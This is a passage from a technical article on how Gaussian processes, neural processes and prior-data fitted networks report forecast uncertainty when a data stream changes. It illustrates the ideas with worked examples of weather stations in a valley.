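This gives about 0.23 at distance 0.5, 0.64 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. If time is the input and the length scale is one hour, these are the variances half an hour, one hour and two hours after station 7 last reported. After two hours without a new report, the last reading is almost worthless and the variance is nearly back at its prior value. This is the right kind of advance warning because the variance grows as the useful information runs out.

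The variance also accounts for redundancy. It rises when an isolated station fails, but hardly at all when others beside it still report.

The same formula gives a variance that does not depend on the values of the readings. If the single reading is 2 °C above or below normal, the forecast for an hour later is 1.2 °C above or below normal, with a variance of 0.64 in both cases. A broken sensor that reports the same temperature every ten minutes therefore lowers the variance exactly as much as a working one on the same schedule.

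Suppose the forecaster for the flooded meadow takes the hour, the sun and the wind as inputs, and holds twenty readings from before the flooding, taken in practically identical conditions and all about 1 °C above normal. The flooding cools such afternoons by 2 °C, so they are now 1 °C below normal. Before the first new reading, the variance of the function's value is 0.0005, the same as if the meadow had stayed dry. After twenty new readings, the mean has moved only to 0 °C, while the variance has halved to 0.00025. The next reading will be about 1 °C below the forecast, although σ is only 0.10 °C. The variance fell even though the new readings contradicted the old ones, because the formula assumes that all forty are consistent information about one unchanging function.

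Recent outcomes are a partial exception when they serve as inputs, because the variance then depends on their values through x\*. If the cool readings after the flooding form a pattern that was rare in the training data, the variance of the next forecast rises. But this happens only after the first surprising outcome, and not at all if the new readings look like those of an ordinary cloudy day.

The variance at unfamiliar inputs also has an upper limit. It can never exceed the prior variance s², because the formula subtracts from s². In December σ rises, but no higher than s. If the operator set s² from summer data and winter departures are four times as large, even the model's widest possible interval is too narrow.

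### The wrong length scale

Now suppose the kernel is wrong, so that the model assumes a length scale of 2 while the true one is still 1, with everything else as before. At distance 1 the assumed covariance is exp(−1/8) = 0.882, so the stated variance is 1 − 0.882² / 1.01 = 0.23. The true function varies twice as quickly as the model assumes, so the reading from an hour ago is much less informative than the stated variance implies.

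The expected squared error follows from the weight that the model gives to the reading, w = 0.882 / 1.01 = 0.874. The true covariance at distance 1 is exp(−1/2) = 0.607. If f is the true value at the new input and y the reading, then

E[(f − wy)²] = 1 − 2w × 0.607 + w² × 1.01 = 1 − 1.060 + 0.771 = 0.71.

The three terms are the variance of f, twice the covariance of f with the forecast, and the variance of the forecast. The expected squared error is therefore about three times the stated variance.

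The 95% interval extends 1.96 × √0.23 = 0.94 to each side of the forecast. The errors are normal with a standard deviation of √0.71 = 0.84, so the interval extends only 1.11 true standard deviations each way and covers about 73% of the function's values. The same calculation at the other two distances gives the rest of this table.

| Distance | Variance with the correct length scale | Variance stated by the wrong model | Actual expected squared error of the wrong model | Coverage of its 95% intervals |
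|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 85% |

At distance 1, the wrong length scale raises the expected squared error by only 12%, from 0.64 to 0.71, but cuts the predictive variance by nearly two thirds. An operator who tracked only the accuracy of the point forecasts might not notice the problem. At distance 2, the forecast is worse than ignoring the reading and predicting the prior mean, which would give an expected squared error of 1.

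*Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) points out that the variance is, by definition, the expected squared error for a function drawn from the model's own posterior. It matches the real expected squared error only if the real function behaves like such a draw. Assuming too short a length scale makes the model too cautious. If the true length scale is 2 and the model assumes 1, the predicted variance at distance 1 is 0.64, but the actual expected squared error is 0.30.

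A single model's intervals can be too narrow in some places and too wide in others. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (2023) gives an example in which the intervals contain less than 80% of the data but are needlessly wide far from the data. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) simulates a mistake like the one above, assuming a length scale of 3 when the true one is 1, and constructs intervals meant to remain valid when the prior is wrong.

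With enough data, a Gaussian process can predict well despite some errors in its kernel. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) describes pairs of different Gaussian processes that are "equivalent" in a technical sense, such as those with kernels exp(−r) and ½ exp(−2r), where r is the distance between inputs. If one of the pair is correct, predictions from the other become optimal as the number of readings grows without limit. With finite data the predictions still differ, and a forecaster whose sensors have just failed has very little data nearby.

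### Overconfidence far from the data

The squared-exponential kernel has a further weakness that affects covariate shift in particular. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (another name for the squared-exponential kernel), prove that its variance can become tiny even where there are no readings nearby. For a single input, noise-free readings and s² = 1, the variance anywhere on an interval of length L that contains n readings is at most

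2 (√2 L / ℓ)²ⁿ / n!,

wherever in the interval the readings lie. If the interval is two length scales long and contains 25 readings, the bound is below 0.005. All 25 could be crowded into the first tenth of the interval, and the variance at the far end would still have to be below 0.005.

The reason is that functions drawn with this kernel are analytic, so smooth that their values on any small stretch determine them everywhere. Under this assumption, a sufficiently detailed record of July's temperatures would in principle determine December's, but few real temperature curves are that regular.

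Measurement noise slows the effect but does not prevent it. Karvonen and Oates show that the variance still shrinks to zero across any bounded region as readings fill some part of it, although they give no rate for the noisy case. For any given set of readings, the variance still returns to s² far enough from the data, but that distance grows as readings accumulate. With two or more inputs, the variance can fail to shrink to zero. If all the weather stations stand along one straight road, for example, the variance at a point off the road stays above some positive value however many stations there are.

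Re-estimating the length scale does not solve this, because a shorter ℓ slows the decline of the variance everywhere, both where there are data and where there are none. Karvonen and Oates recommend Matérn kernels, which produce rougher functions, and suggest order 3/2 or 5/2 as a default. With a Matérn kernel, the variance at a point can approach zero only if there are readings arbitrarily close to it. A warning about unfamiliar inputs requires this property.

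### What re-estimation restores, and when

In practice the kernel settings are rarely known in advance. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2026), in *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes*, describe the usual approach, which is to choose the settings that maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the readings it has seen. With C = K + η²I, its logarithm is

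log p(y) = −½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log |C| − (n/2) log 2π.

This formula does contain y, so observed values can change the variance if the operator re-estimates the settings on the stream, but only after those values have arrived.

The delay is easiest to calculate for a model that re-estimates a single factor by which it multiplies all its variances. The best factor is the average squared standardized residual of the one-step-ahead forecasts. Suppose 1,000 old residuals have an average square of 1, and then a change makes the errors four times as large, so new residuals have an average square of 16. After ten new readings, the factor is 1.15 and σ has risen only 7%. σ takes 250 new readings to double, which is almost 42 hours at one reading every ten minutes. If the estimate uses only the latest 100 residuals, σ doubles after 20 readings, or three hours and twenty minutes, but the estimate is noisier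 in normal times.

Scaling the uncertainty by a common factor corrects its average size but not where it is high. If only station 7 has changed, σ rises at all twelve stations, and by too little at station 7. *Covariance-Boosted Gaussian Processes for Spatiotemporal Irregularities* (2026) describes a method from ionosphere modeling with the same limitation, because it inflates the variance uniformly in space and time when a goodness-of-fit statistic is improbably large.

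Re-estimating the length scale ℓ can correct how the variance grows with distance, but a single reading contains no information about ℓ because its probability depends only on s² and η². The mistake in the worked case therefore can't be detected from that case's data. With independent pairs of readings one unit apart, the forecaster would need about six pairs, on average, to favour the correct length scale of 1 over 2 by odds of 20 to 1.

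Settings can also compensate for one another. *Regression* shows this with data generated at a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With the length scale held at 3, the best-fitting noise standard deviation is 0.89. The model then treats real variation in the function as measurement noise. Its intervals for new readings become wide enough on average, but they are wide everywhere, even right next to a reading, so they are much less useful for identifying when a forecast is unreliable. If the length scale is also fitted, the marginal likelihood clearly favours the correct settings.

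Fitting the kernel to the data also carries a risk. *Covariance-Boosted Gaussian Processes for Spatiotemporal Irregularities* warns that methods which adapt to observed values can become very overconfident where data are sparse. For example, a model fitted to a few calm days with half the stations offline might treat the whole valley as slowly varying.

Computation adds to the delay. Waxman and colleagues explain that an exact update with n readings takes on the order of n² operations; recomputing everything takes on the order of n³. For a year of readings from station 7 alone, the matrix K has about 2.8 billion entries. Operators therefore either discard old readings or use sparse approximations, which summarize the data with a few representative points. In *Streaming Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations*, Bui, Nguyen and Turner (2017) developed a way to update both the summary and the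 kernel settings as data arrive. They found that earlier methods relied on hand-made rules for the settings, forgot old data catastrophically or adapted slowly.

### Forgetting the former regime

Even with perfect kernel settings, the twenty readings from the dry meadow still hold the variance down and pull the mean toward the old value. One remedy is to add time as an input. A reading from last month is then distant from today's input even if the weather was identical, so its influence fades at a rate set by the time length scale. But the variance still does not rise on the day of the flooding, because the readings arrive on the same schedule as before.

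Another remedy is to assume that the function drifts. Waxman and colleagues describe models that represent the function by a set of coefficients and add a little variance to each one at every step. For the readings under identical conditions, such a model reduces to a single coefficient. With noise variance 0.01 and an added variance of 0.001 per reading, the forecaster eventually corrects 27% of its remaining error with each new reading. Five readings after the flooding, the 2 °C error is down to about 0.4 °C. Without the added variance, and with twenty old readings, it would still be 1.6 °C.

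σ for the next reading, however, stays at about 0.12 °C before, during and after the change. The drift model is always prepared for a little change and never reacts to a large one. It recovers quickly, which limits the number of bad forecasts, but it does not warn of them.

Another way to forget is to pull the whole distribution back toward the prior. A simple rule replaces a variance v with λv + (1 − λ)s² at every step, where s² is the prior variance and the forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1. With s² = 1 and λ = 0.8, a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.21 after one step without new data and 0.37 after two. *Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Signal Processing* (2013) illustrates a step with the same factor, in which the mean moves toward the prior mean and the error bars widen. In *Adaptive Sparse Gaussian Process*, Gómez-Verdejo, Parrado-Hernández and Martínez-Ramón (2023) built a forgetting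 factor into a sparse model that can update with one pass of computation per reading.

With a fixed λ, the variance responds to gaps in the data but not to forecast errors. *Kalman Filter for Online Classification of Non-Stationary Data* (2023) therefore learns the forgetting rate from the stream, adjusting it after each outcome in the direction that would have made that outcome more probable. A large error increases forgetting, which widens the next forecasts, but the first bad forecast still comes without a warning. For ordinary time series, the method also stops pulling the mean toward zero, because zero is often a poor guess for a series' level.

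### Change-point models

A change-point model allows for the possibility that past readings are no longer relevant at all. In *Gaussian Process Change Point Models*, Saatçi, Turner and Rasmussen (2010) calculate a probability for every possible length of time since the last change. For each length, they make a forecast using only the readings since that change, then average the forecasts, weighted by these probabilities. After a very surprising reading, a recent change becomes more probable. The forecast is then based on very few readings, so its variance is high again for most inputs. With one reading since the change, the variances are the same as in the first worked case.

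How fast this happens depends on the size of the change. In the example with twenty old readings near +1 °C, suppose the model gives a 1% chance that a change has just occurred. A single new reading of −1 °C makes a change practically certain, because it is so improbable under the old regime. If the new readings are at 0.8 °C, two noise standard deviations below the old level, the first one lowers the probability of a change to 0.5%, because a new regime could have produced almost any value. A change becomes more likely than not only after five such readings.

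Saatçi and colleagues tested their models on several real series, measuring log score and squared error (lower is better for both). On the movements of dancing honeybees, adding change points to a Gaussian process over time cut the log score from 8.02 to 4.54 and the squared error from 8.44 to 3.13. On annual low-water levels of the Nile, the same addition made no difference.

Daily snowfall at Whistler in Canada gives the most direct evidence about stated uncertainty. A model whose kernel settings could change with each regime had a log score of −1.98 (lower is better), against 1.28 for a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a drifting quantity. Their squared errors were almost identical, at 0.618 and 0.614, so the improvement came from the predictive distributions and not from better point forecasts. Saatçi and colleagues attribute the advantage to changing noise levels, since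 snowfall varies widely during storms and is zero between them. Part of the gain probably comes from the snowless days, when a model with a tiny σ around zero gets an extremely good log score. The gain is therefore weaker evidence that σ rose before the first day of a storm.

Change-point models depend on their own assumptions about how often changes occur and what a normal regime looks like. In *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2019), Han, Lee and colleagues add statistical tests that confirm or reject a suspected change in the kernel, and report that their method finds changes even when the settings are imprecise. *Change Surfaces for Expressive Multidimensional Changepoints and Counterfactual Prediction* (2018) replaces the abrupt switch with a gradual one, which suits slow changes, such as the arrival of winter, better than sudden ones, such as the flooding of a meadow.

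### Which shifts move the variance

The table assumes a kernel that is roughly right at the start. "Adaptation" means re-estimation, learned forgetting or a change-point model.

| Change | Variance with fixed settings | Why | What adaptation adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations on the north slope fall silent (sparse observations) | Rises at once | The nearest remaining readings are farther away | Little is needed |
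| December brings inputs outside the training range (covariate shift) | Rises at once, but never above the prior variance | The new inputs are far from the old ones; the rise may be small if the length scale is too long or the kernel too smooth | A higher prior variance, after large errors |
| Still nights become more common, but the training data include many (covariate shift within the known range) | Stays low | Similar readings are nearby, so the forecasts should remain sound | Nothing is needed |
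| The meadow floods (concept shift) | Does not rise, and falls as readings accumulate | The formula contains the inputs but not the outcomes | A rise after the first misses |
| The meadow floods, and recent readings are among the inputs (concept shift) | May rise after the first odd readings | Those readings make the next input unfamiliar | A further rise after misses |
| Temperatures begin to vary faster, or sensors become noisier (change in the kernel or noise) | Does not rise | The length scale and the noise variance are fixed | A rise once new readings outweigh old ones |

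## How neural processes learn when to be uncertain

A Gaussian process with fixed settings computes its variance from the inputs alone. In a neural process, a network computes σ from the whole context set, including the outcomes, and training rather than a fixed formula determines how σ responds to them. An operator can therefore count on σ to rise after a change in the valley only if the training tasks included similar changes.

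### Encode, average, decode

Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, introduced the simplest version. Suppose the context set C holds n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ might be a time, a place and the wind speed, and yᵢ the temperature. The conditional neural process then makes a forecast in three steps:

1. An encoder network h turns each pair into a list of numbers, rᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ).
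2. The model averages these lists into a single summary, r = (1/n) Σ rᵢ.
3. A decoder network g takes the summary and the new input x\* and outputs a mean and a variance, (μ, σ²) = g(x\*, r).

In the experiments on curves, each list had 128 numbers. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) describes the result as two learned maps, which take a data set to a mean function and a variance function. Both maps are defined on the full data set, so the variance can depend on y as well as x.

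Training uses many tasks. A task is one function with its own readings, such as a week of temperatures in one valley. At each training step the computer draws a task, picks a random number of its readings as the context set, and has the network predict the task's readings from them. It then adjusts the weights of h and g to reduce the average log score,

loss = −E[log q(y | x, C)],

where q is the density of the predictive distribution. The next step uses another task and a context set of another size. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. To make forecasts for a new valley, the network needs only a context set from that valley.

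### Why a thin context widens the forecast

The network learns to output a large σ when readings are few because the log score it is trained on is proper. Many training tasks are compatible with a small context set, and their outcomes at x\* differ. The normal distribution with the lowest expected loss has the same mean and variance as those outcomes. The best σ is therefore large after a single reading and smaller after fifty well-placed readings, which rule out most of the tasks.

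Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, state this in general form. Let p(y | x, C) be the distribution of the outcome across all training tasks, given the context set. For one C and one x, the average of −log q is the entropy of p plus the KL divergence from p to q, a measure of how much q differs from p that is zero only if they are equal. The entropy doesn't depend on the network, so

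loss = E[KL(p(· | x, C) ‖ q(· | x, C))] + constant.

Minimizing the loss therefore brings q closer to p. For example, if the training functions come from a Gaussian process, that process's own formulas give the best forecasts.

Garnelo and colleagues tested this on curves drawn from a Gaussian process, using 5 and then 50 context points. The predictive uncertainty shrank as the context grew, and the forecasts came close to those of a Gaussian process with the correct settings, though they were less smooth. In a second test, the network filled in images of handwritten digits. When the context was a single black pixel at the edge, which fits almost any digit, the network predicted the average of all the digits.

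The range of context sizes in training matters too. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Neural Processes Maintain Calibrated Biomass Estimates Across Spatiotemporal Gaps and Disturbance*, credit their model's calibration to training it always to predict at unobserved locations. They put between 30% and 70% of each area's observations in the context set. If an operator trained the valley's forecaster that way, a storm that left only 10% of the usual readings could produce a smaller context than any in training.

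A drawback of averaging is that r does not directly encode the number of readings, n. One reading of +1 °C and twenty identical readings under the same conditions give the same r, and so the same σ. In a Gaussian process, the variance of the function's value at that input would be much smaller after twenty readings than after one. Real readings differ in time and value, so r contains indirect evidence of n, and a designer can also supply n as an extra input.

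### When readings disagree

Because the calculation uses outcomes, contradictory readings can widen the forecast. Suppose each training task is a weather site, and the sites' usual temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 °C. Readings vary around each site's usual temperature with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C at the half of sites that are sheltered and 2 °C at the half that are exposed. The forecaster receives two readings taken in the same conditions at an unknown site and has to predict a third.

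If both readings equal the average over all sites, there is an 83% probability that the site is sheltered, and the best σ is 1.1 °C. If one reading is 2 °C above that average and the other is 2 °C below, the site is almost certainly exposed, and the best σ is 2.3 °C. A Gaussian process with fixed settings would give the same σ in both cases.

Without the exposed sites in training, the best σ is 0.6 °C for any pair of readings. Two readings 4 °C apart would practically never occur in such training, so the loss hardly constrains what the network outputs for them. σ might rise, stay at 0.6 °C or even fall. This is because the formula from Müller and colleagues averages over context sets from the training tasks, so a large error on a context set that almost never occurs there adds almost nothing to the loss.

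The same applies to the flooded meadow. If some training sites change abruptly, the network can learn to widen σ after a few odd readings, because doing so lowers the loss. Garnelo and colleagues trained a network on curves that switch between two kernel settings at a random point. They report similarly good performance and had to change only the training data. The first forecast after the flooding would still come without a warning, as it would with a Gaussian process that adapts.

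In a conditional neural process, a long record also dilutes each new reading. Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, writes out the change in the summary when the pair (x, y) arrives:

r_new − r = (h(x, y) − r) / (n + 1).

If the context holds twenty old readings from the dry meadow, the first wet reading moves the summary 1/21 of the way toward its own encoding. If the context holds a year of readings taken every ten minutes, the first wet reading moves the summary about 1/50,000 of the way. Unless the decoder is extremely sensitive to r, σ will hardly change after one contradictory reading, or even after a day of them. The operator can avoid this by keeping the context short, but a short context holds less information.

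### Latent variables, attention and transformers

A conditional neural process makes a separate forecast for each target. It might give a 50% chance of frost in each of the next six hours. If the hours were independent, the chance of frost in all six would be under 2%, but temperatures in neighbouring hours move together, so the real chance could be close to 50%. Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Processes*, added a latent variable that can represent this dependence. The model turns the average r into a probability distribution, draws a value z from it and passes z to the decoder (*The Neural Process Family*, 2022). Each draw of z gives one whole temperature curve, and the spread between draws reflects uncertainty about the function as a whole.

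Young and Keshav write that these draws raise the variance when context points are sparse or contradictory. But the latent variable is only one part of a larger model, and we can't tell from calibration results for the whole model how much of the effect comes from that part.

A second extension, the attentive neural process, computes a separate summary for each target. *Exploring Convolutional Neural Processes for Weather Downscaling* (2026) calls a single summary a possible bottleneck when the function has a rich spatial structure, because one list of numbers has to serve every target. The attentive neural process builds each summary with attention, a weighted average whose weights the network calculates from the target and each context point. A forecast for station 7 can then rely mostly on stations 6 and 8. This could also make σ more local, so that it rises on the north slope when stations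 there fail and stays low elsewhere. But the weights still add up to 1, so the network can't determine the number of readings from attention alone.

Transformer neural processes also apply attention among the context readings, in several layers. How the network represents one reading can then depend on the others. If eleven stations report a cold front and one does not, the network can represent the twelfth station's reading as a probable fault before it makes a forecast. Whether it learns to do this depends on the training tasks.

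### Updating the context on a stream

Updating a conditional neural process takes very little computation. The computer encodes the new reading and adjusts the running average, which takes the same time however long the stream has been. In a standard transformer neural process, every reading attends to every other, so a new reading changes the representations of all the old ones, and the computer has to re-encode the entire context. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of readings. For a year of data from station 7, each update requires about 2.8 billion comparisons per layer.

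Mortimer and colleagues designed the Incremental Transformer Neural Process to avoid this. In attention, each reading has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a reading's query with the keys of other readings to get weights, which it uses to average their values. The incremental model adds a causal mask, which lets each reading attend only to itself and earlier ones. A new reading therefore can't change the representations of the old ones, so the model can store their keys and values. For each update, it compares one new query per layer with the stored keys. With a year of data from station 7, an update takes about 53,000 comparisons per layer instead of 2.8 billion. The computation per update grows linearly with the length of the stream instead of quadratically, but the memory needed for the stored keys and values also grows with the stream.

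The mask also allows more efficient training. In a variant called incTNP-Seq, one pass over a sequence of N readings trains the network to predict the second reading from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. Each sequence provides almost every context size from 1 to N − 1, including very small ones. A standard transformer can't train this way, because a target could attend to its own outcome later in the sequence.

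Mortimer and colleagues compared the models on curves from Gaussian processes and on temperatures from weather stations in Africa and Europe. They trained the temperature models to fill gaps in the record, then tested them on both gap-filling and forecasting. The table gives average log scores (lower is better) when the models predict each target separately.

| Model | Curves | Temperature, filling gaps | Temperature, forecasting |
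|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional neural process | −0.20 | 2.24 | 2.39 |
| Standard transformer | −0.43 | 1.70 | 2.57 |
| Incremental transformer | −0.42 | 1.71 | 2.54 |
| incTNP-Seq | −0.43 | 1.69 | 1.88 |

On the tasks the models were trained for, the mask lowers performance only slightly, and incTNP-Seq makes up for the drop. Each model was trained only once, so the smallest gaps between the transformers may be due to chance.

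The last column shows that an advantage in filling gaps may not transfer to forecasting. The standard transformer was far better than the conditional neural process at filling gaps, but worse at forecasting. Mortimer and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between training and test and to strong correlations among the targets, and suspect that the simpler model did better because it underfits. When the standard transformer predicted the targets one at a time, with the earlier outcomes in its context, its score improved from 2.57 to 1.75. The log scores alone don't show how much of the deterioration came from larger errors and how much from a σ that was too small.

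### Training on simulated tasks

Real tasks are often too scarce for this kind of training, so many developers simulate them. Müller and colleagues call a network trained this way a prior-data fitted network. Its designer writes a program that generates artificial datasets, then trains a transformer to predict held-out outcomes in them. The program serves as a Bayesian prior. Müller and colleagues also replace the normal distribution with a histogram, so the forecast can have two peaks when either of two values is plausible.

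When Müller and colleagues tested their network with two readings from a Gaussian process, its intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. They then drew the kernel settings at random for each dataset, which makes an exact calculation impossible. By log score, the network came closer to the correct distribution than two standard approximations did, and it was at least 200 times faster. The test with random settings is more relevant to a stream, because a Gaussian process has to re-estimate its settings, while the network accounts for uncertain settings each time it makes a forecast. *Universal priors* (2026) likewise finds, in a different estimation problem, that a pretrained transformer comes remarkably close to the ideal Bayesian answer under its training distribution.

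The output is still a single predictive distribution. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) points out that this distribution mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

### Outside the training tasks

The guarantee from the training loss covers only tasks like those in training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that TabPFN, a widely used prior-data fitted network for tabular data, is calibrated only where the simulated tasks it was trained on adequately capture the structure of the real data. Experiments are needed to show how well calibration carries over to other data.

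Uncertainty learned in pretraining carries over quite well to ordinary real data. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven pretrained models that output predictive distributions, including several versions of TabPFN, on 81 real regression datasets. Their 90% intervals usually covered close to 90% of outcomes without any correction. Coverage in the worst region of the inputs was lower for every model, though only slightly for the best. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports slightly less favourable results. In nine test problems, TabPFN's own prediction regions contained between 88% and 95% of outcomes, while corrected versions contained about 95%.

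Zhao and colleagues used datasets that were new to the method, but they split each one at random, so the test data came from the same distribution as the context. The results therefore don't show how the method performs under distribution shift. The researchers also tried to predict calibration from dataset characteristics, such as size and the strength of the relation between inputs and outcome. These characteristics predicted accuracy fairly well but coverage errors poorly, so an operator would have trouble telling in advance whether a pretrained model suits a new stream.

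Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, provide evidence on contexts with few data points. They compared TabPFN with Gaussian processes on functions from engineering and optimization, without adapting TabPFN to them. The table shows results for three of these functions with little noise. It gives errors and 95% interval widths as multiples of the outcome's standard deviation.

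| Function | Training points | TabPFN error | TabPFN width | Gaussian process error | Gaussian process width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbrock, 10 inputs | 100 | 0.38 | 2.02 | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Rosenbrock, 10 inputs | 400 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 1.19 |
| Griewank, 10 inputs | 100 | 0.51 | 2.27 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Griewank, 10 inputs | 400 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Buckling, 4 inputs | 40 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
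| Buckling, 4 inputs | 160 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

TabPFN's intervals are about four to five times as wide with the smaller training set, and its errors grow by a similar factor. It therefore widens its intervals when data are scarce even on functions that its developers did not build into the training program. Johnson and colleagues conclude that Gaussian processes often have better accuracy and uncertainty when data are scarce, and their advantage is very large on the Griewank function, where the kernel suits the problem. On the buckling problem with 40 points, the Gaussian process had smaller errors than TabPFN, but its intervals were much too narrow. On a measure that adds the interval width to a penalty for outcomes outside the interval, the Gaussian process scored 1.57, of which 1.52 was penalty, while TabPFN scored 0.66, with almost no penalty.

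Learned uncertainty can also respond correctly to functions outside the training range. *Active operator learning with predictive uncertainty quantification for partial differential equations* (2025) reports this for a neural operator, a different kind of network that maps one function to another. Its errors and stated uncertainty both rose when the input functions varied over shorter length scales than any in training, and neither rose when the length scales were longer than any in training. A user would want this behavior, but the result covers only one type of shift, which the network could detect from the inputs.

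More data doesn't guarantee correct forecasts either. In *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Nagler (2023) separates a predictor's variance, which is how much its output would change with a different sample of data, from its bias, which is its average error across such samples. The variance vanishes as the influence of each reading shrinks, but the bias vanishes only if the predictor also concentrates on readings close to the new input. Nagler finds that the transformers in use at the time did not ensure this, so on a long stream, such a network's forecasts could converge to the wrong value.

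One practical remedy is to continue training on real data. *Sim2Real for Environmental Neural Processes* (2023) trains a neural process on reanalysis data, a simulator's gridded reconstruction of past weather, then fine-tunes it on a smaller set of readings from real stations. In the valley, this would help with the difference between simulated and real summers, but not with winter unless the real readings included winter data.

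### Whether successive forecasts cohere

In a Gaussian process, each new forecast follows from the earlier ones by the rules of probability. This property, called conditional consistency, may not hold when a neural process updates its forecasts. For example, a conditional neural process models the temperatures at stations 5 and 7 as independent given the context, which implies that learning the temperature at station 5 should not change the forecast for station 7. But the forecast for station 7 does change when the reading from station 5 is added to the context set.

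Young measures this inconsistency by the KL divergence between the forecasts for station 7 before and after the update. For conditional neural processes with suitably smooth decoders, the divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of context points. With typical constants, it is negligible at 100 context points (around 0.0001) but can matter with fewer than ten, especially when the new reading is very surprising. Young observes that a divergence of zero would mean new evidence does not change the forecast, so the measure reflects how strongly the model updates as well as how incoherent it is. The divergence is very small after a long stream because of the same dilution that stops σ from reacting to the flooded meadow.

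Incoherence also appears when the same readings arrive in different orders. Suppose a forecaster gives station 5 a 50% chance of frost and, after observing frost there, gives station 7 an 80% chance. The probability of frost at both is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the same forecaster starts with station 7, it gives a 60% chance of frost there and, after observing frost, a 60% chance at station 5. The probability of frost at both is now 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and no single joint distribution gives both 0.40 and 0.36.

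The KL gap of Mortimer and colleagues extends this comparison to whole sequences. For N outcomes in a given order, multiply the one-step predictive densities:

q(y₁, …, y_N) = q(y₁) q(y₂ | y₁) … q(y_N | y₁, …, y_N₋₁),

where each factor also depends on the inputs and the initial context. Let q̂ be the average of this product over all possible orders. In the frost example, q̂ would be 0.38 for frost at both stations. Then

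KL gap = E[KL(q ‖ q̂)],

with the expectation taken over the inputs. The gap is zero if every order gives the same joint distribution, as it does for an exact Gaussian process. If the order of the readings truly carries no information beyond their inputs, Mortimer and colleagues prove that q̂ is at least as close to the true distribution as q, and that the KL gap is exactly the difference. It therefore measures how much accuracy the dependence on order costs.

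Most of the incoherence seems to come from how neural processes update in general and very little from the causal mask, at least on short streams that resemble the training data. The mask makes order matter even within a fixed context set, which could increase the gap. Mortimer and colleagues tested this on curves from Gaussian processes. They started with 20 context points and predicted 40 targets one at a time, adding each true value to the context after its prediction. They repeated this with the same data in many random orders. The incremental models, particularly incTNP-Seq, had a KL gap comparable to that of the standard transformer. WISKI, an approximate Gaussian process for streams, had a larger gap and worse predictions.

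### Coherence and calibration

Forecasts with a small KL gap can still be poorly calibrated. The Gaussian process with the wrong length scale in the previous section had a KL gap of zero, yet its intervals were far too narrow. Mortimer and colleagues note that a forecaster can also be perfectly coherent by being uninformative, so they report the log score alongside the gap. The climatological forecaster, which ignores all new readings, is coherent in this way.

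Calibration also does not require coherence. Suppose a forecaster uses the reading at station 5 to predict station 7 but ignores station 7 when it predicts station 5. Both forecasts can be calibrated, because ignoring information can widen a forecast without making its probabilities wrong. But the forecasts are incoherent, because predicting the stations in a different order gives a different joint distribution. *TabMGP* (2025) gives a similar example in practice, using TabPFN's predictions to quantify uncertainty about features of the data distribution. Its diagnostics could not confirm that these predictions meet the mathematical conditions that would guarantee the method works, but its coverage was still close to the stated level.

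Coherence matters most to an operator who needs joint forecasts, such as the chance of six hours of frost in a row. For a warning at the next time step, σ only has to match the errors in the one order in which the readings arrive.

Ignoring the order of readings can be harmful after a concept shift. If time is not an input, a forecaster with a KL gap of zero gives the same forecast whether twenty dry readings came before twenty wet ones or the two kinds alternated. In the first case the meadow has probably flooded permanently, so the forecaster should give more weight to recent readings. The incremental transformer is sensitive to order and could learn to do this if its training streams contained such changes. Mortimer and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with shifting streams.

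## Simulated streams whose rules change midway

In a simulation, the researcher decides when the rules change and can work out the best possible forecast at every step. Mortimer and colleagues used one to test how well neural processes forecast a stream that changes from one function to another. Their transformer models recovered after the change, although no function in their training had changed partway through. The measure they plotted can't show whether σ warned of the bad forecasts before the recovery.

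### A stream that blends two functions

The stream comes from a Gaussian process with a "change-surface" kernel, adapted from a 2016 proposal by Herlands and colleagues. Each observation has an input x and a position t in the stream, and the kernel is

k((x, t), (x′, t′)) = (1 − ω(t))(1 − ω(t′)) k₁(x, x′) + ω(t) ω(t′) k₂(x, x′),

where k₁ is the old kernel, k₂ is the new one and ω(t) is the weight of the new one:

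ω(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − t₀) / τ)).

At the midpoint t₀, both kernels have equal weight. The transition rate τ sets how gradual the change is, with larger values for slower changes. One can get the same stream by drawing a function f₁ with kernel k₁ and a function f₂ with kernel k₂, then following

f(x, t) = (1 − ω(t)) f₁(x) + ω(t) f₂(x).

No term in the kernel links f₁ to f₂, so they are independent draws, and knowing f₁ perfectly would not help predict f₂. This concept shift is more severe than the one in the flooded meadow, where afternoons warmed by two degrees less but were otherwise much the same.

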